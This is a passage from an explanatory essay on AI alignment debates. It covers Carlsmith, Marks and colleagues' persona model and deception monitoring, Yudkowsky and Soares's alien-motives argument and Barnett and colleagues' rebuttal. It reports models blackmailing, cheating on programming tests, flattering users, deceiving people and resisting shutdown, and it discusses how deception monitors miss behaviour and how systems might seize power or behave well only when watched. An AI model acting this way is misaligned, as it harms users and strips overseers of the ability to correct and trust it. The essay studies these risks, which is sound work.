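although no part of the picture looks noticeably different. If we change the numbers by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.04. The classifier may therefore cope very well with blurry or noisy pictures and still fail on one that somebody has searched for. Real classifiers are more complicated than this, but people find adversarial images for them in much the same way, by calculating which small changes would raise the wrong score. Rane and colleagues report that classifiers that withstand such changes also rely on parts of the picture that make more sense to people, which suggests that more human-like concepts would reduce the problem.

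Carlsmith points out that image classifiers are alien enough to make mistakes no human would make, but still reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training. Recognising cats in new pictures requires less agreement with humans about what a cat is than producing the most cat-like picture possible. Carlsmith thinks safety depends mostly on the easier task of recognition, because a system has to identify harmful options and reject them.

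To illustrate this, he imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference needn't be dangerous. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty might disagree about a far-fetched example, but you could still trust both not to lie to you about money. An honest person also usually rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

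Using a concept to filter a system's options helps, but the system still searches among the options that pass. Suppose a system is trying to make as much money as possible, and 50 of its options would make a lot of money by dangerous means. Its filter has a 99 per cent chance of catching each one. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 gets through, and the system may then choose it because it makes the most money. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, and Carlsmith considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to building systems that accept correction. The other is getting the weight of a prohibition right. A system that gives too little weight to avoiding lies will lie when enough is at stake, while one that gives it too much may become useless because it avoids saying anything that might count as a lie.

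His answer is to limit what the system can do as well as what it wants. If its surroundings leave it only five dangerous options instead of 50, the chance that one gets through the same filter falls to about 5 per cent. This works best for systems that aren't much more capable than the people supervising them, because a system that is good enough at finding new options will have more than five.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that strange behaviour on adversarial inputs is weak evidence about superintelligent AI, because there is no reason to expect its environment to choose inputs that make it fail. That would be true of a system that only reacts to what it encounters. But a system that compares thousands of plans by its own standard doesn't need an outside attacker to fail, because its search can find the plans on which that standard is wrong.

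### What a check for familiar concepts can miss

If AI systems use human concepts, people who inspect them know what to look for. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also expect a model to represent its own deception much as it represents deception by people in its training data. Researchers could then use stories about liars to find a direction in the model's activations that represents deception, and watch for it while the model runs. Anthropic already monitors its models for a list of such traits before releasing them.

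Someone who looks for deception this way may miss a process that does the same harm without anything like a human lie. Earlier sections described two ways this could happen. A method that describes activations in words can't find a concept that has no word, and Claude said it had used the schoolbook method of addition when its activations showed a different one. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own evidence. Features that a model learned from human text may be easier to understand than features it developed later, so researchers would mostly find the familiar ones. Marks and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, named after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

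They also describe a mechanism that would be hard to find by studying the Assistant. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking for as long as possible. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems to be losing interest. The system as a whole would then act as if it had the goal of keeping users talking, even if each character was honest and had no such goal. Checking every character for manipulative motives would therefore not reveal the problem.

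One experiment suggests that later training can affect more than the Assistant character, including text the model writes in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a message in which a user says they will flip a coin. If the coin lands on heads, Claude has to solve an easy probability problem, and if tails, it has to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message by saying how the coin landed, and it gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. In many variations of this test it favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while the version of the model before assistant training usually treated heads and tails about equally.

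Marks and colleagues discuss several explanations for results like this. At one extreme, the language model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it has no goals, and any apparent goals belong to a character it simulates, just as the laws of physics have no goals but people do. They don't think the evidence settles the matter, but they point out that models trained as assistants mostly continue ordinary documents much as they did before that training, which would be surprising if a separate agent with stable goals were controlling the model.

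The best reply to the worry about hidden processing is that inspectors can do more than look for familiar concepts. They can also test what a system does and trace its steps without deciding beforehand what those steps mean. But tracing is slow and incomplete for large models, and tests can miss behaviour that occurs only in situations nobody thought of. A check for deception therefore provides useful evidence when it finds something, but much weaker evidence of safety when it finds nothing.

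This gap may matter more as AI systems are trained with more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues hadn't found their model less accurate after a large increase in reinforcement learning during 2025. But they think a further increase could produce goals that don't belong to any character, especially if AI systems learn to do jobs for which there is no human example, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

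### Yudkowsky and Soares on alien motives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods would give a superintelligent AI motives very unlike ours, and that it would destroy or disempower humanity while acting on them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their argument with an example from evolution. Liking sweet things helped our ancestors survive because it led them to eat food rich in energy. Once people had the technology, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. A motive that evolution favoured because it produced useful behaviour later produced different behaviour.

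Training might do something similar to an AI system. A system that learned to please people could discover that it gets the most approval by drugging them. Or it could have a preference nobody can guess, which training rewarded because it happened to lead to helpful behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that such a system would hate us. People destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land, though most of them have nothing against orangutans.

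The argument that AI systems are dangerous doesn't depend on their having alien concepts. A system could understand that people don't want it to drug them and do it anyway. Shared concepts weaken the argument only if they also make human motives more likely, as Carlsmith and the persona model suggest.

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares present hardly any evidence for alien motives. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases they think support their theory, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tasks, ChatGPT's excessive flattery after an update, and a period when the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the cases fit a theory of human motives better.

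This is convincing for Grok, since antisemitism is a human idea that a model is unlikely to invent without reading about it. It is less convincing for the cheating, because any system that learns from test results can be rewarded for cheating, whatever its motives. Even if every case on the list is human, that doesn't make the systems safe. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent person would also be dangerous, because people have selfish preferences and disagree with each other.

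Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only our genes, which contain far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. AI training adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, where the results are easier to predict. For example, children raised in a culture that considers it immoral to charge interest on a loan will usually think so too. The difference between genes and weights does weaken the argument that training must be as unpredictable as evolution. But children who learn this rule already have human brains, with a tendency to care about the approval of people around them. The two sides disagree partly about whether a network has anything equivalent.

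Barnett and colleagues' more general complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by a model as evidence of alien drives, but say that friendly behaviour shows little because developers have trained the model to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The suspicion could be true, but it is silly to believe it without evidence.

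The comparison is unfair in one respect, because we already know a great deal about a colleague who bakes something, and much less about how a language model comes to act as it does. But asking for a test is reasonable, and Carlsmith does so too. If someone becomes more worried when a chatbot behaves strangely, they should become less worried when most chatbots don't. By late 2025 he had seen models deceive people and resist shutdown, but mostly for reasons a person could follow, such as finishing a task or protecting their own harmlessness. He had not seen a convincing case of a model doing so to pursue an alien long-term goal, though he warned that this could change quickly. The friendly behaviour of chatbots is also limited evidence about systems that work for hours without supervision and have many more chances to do harm.

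Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Barnett and colleagues about how many chances people will get to make AI systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that safety methods can be tested only on systems too weak to take over, but must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI systems are like Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but couldn't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at that level, developers can find and correct problems, as they did with earlier language models. This helps most with problems that show up early, and less if a system behaves well because it detects that people are watching.

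### Reliable refusal instead of human motives

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems built with current methods will have somewhat alien motives, but he disputes that this would be fatal. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI's values have to be exactly right because it will end up running the world. He agrees that nobody knows how to build an AI that could do that safely. He adds that even an AI with perfect values might take over to put them into practice, so the usual arguments about motives don't cover how to build a system that leaves people in charge.

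His alternative is a system that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as resist a shutdown. Whether it will try to seize power depends on four things:

- how satisfied it is with the best option that doesn't involve disobedience
- how strongly it objects to the actions a takeover would require
- how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt
- how much it wants the power it could gain

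A strange motive is dangerous mainly if it increases the last of these and the other three don't outweigh the increase. An AI with an inexplicable fondness for prime numbers might be harmless, while one that wants to be remembered forever, as many people do, might be a serious threat.

Carlsmith means refusals that apply to actions, not to their long-term results. A system that refuses to lie in this way won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five next week. A system that tried to minimise its total number of lies would have a reason to tell that one lie, and perhaps to stop anyone from changing its goals. Companies will still want systems that pursue long-term results, such as a profit over ten years, so Carlsmith doesn't expect to avoid the conflict between ambition and restraint altogether. But a system could pursue the profit because someone told it to, and stop when they told it to.

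Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave out an important step. If a system has alien motives, it will do something strange in some situations, but people may never put it in those situations, and the strange thing may not be an attempt to seize power. An AI that started answering every question in rhyme would be showing an alien motive without endangering anyone. Carlsmith hasn't seen an argument that a slightly wrong habit of refusal leads to a takeover, comparable to the existing arguments that slightly wrong values lead to terrible results when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can. He says he would like to see one.

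That puts the burden of proof on the other side, which seems a fair reply to people who are certain of disaster. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to use a powerful system, because the lack of an argument that refusals will fail isn't evidence that they will hold. Nobody can safely test whether a system would refuse a real chance to take over, so developers have to infer it from how the system behaves when it has no such chance. Carlsmith admits that alien motives make this inference harder, since people are worse at predicting how an unfamiliar concept will apply to a new case. He is also very worried that a system might deliberately behave well until the chance is real.

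Shared concepts can reduce the danger even if an AI system's motives aren't human. When a user writes "make money, but don't break the law", the system has to understand what counts as breaking the law, including in cases the user didn't think of. The closer its concept is to ours, the fewer of these cases it will get wrong and the easier its mistakes will be to predict. But this only helps if the system also gives enough weight to obeying the law when breaking it would be profitable.

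Carlsmith's optimism is mostly about systems of intermediate ability. He thinks they could do a great deal of useful research on making later systems safe if they follow instructions about as reliably as chatbots did in 2025. He shares much of the alarm that the people he criticises feel about superintelligent systems. He thinks tangled and poorly understood motives might keep such a system obedient, but that people should try very hard not to depend on them.
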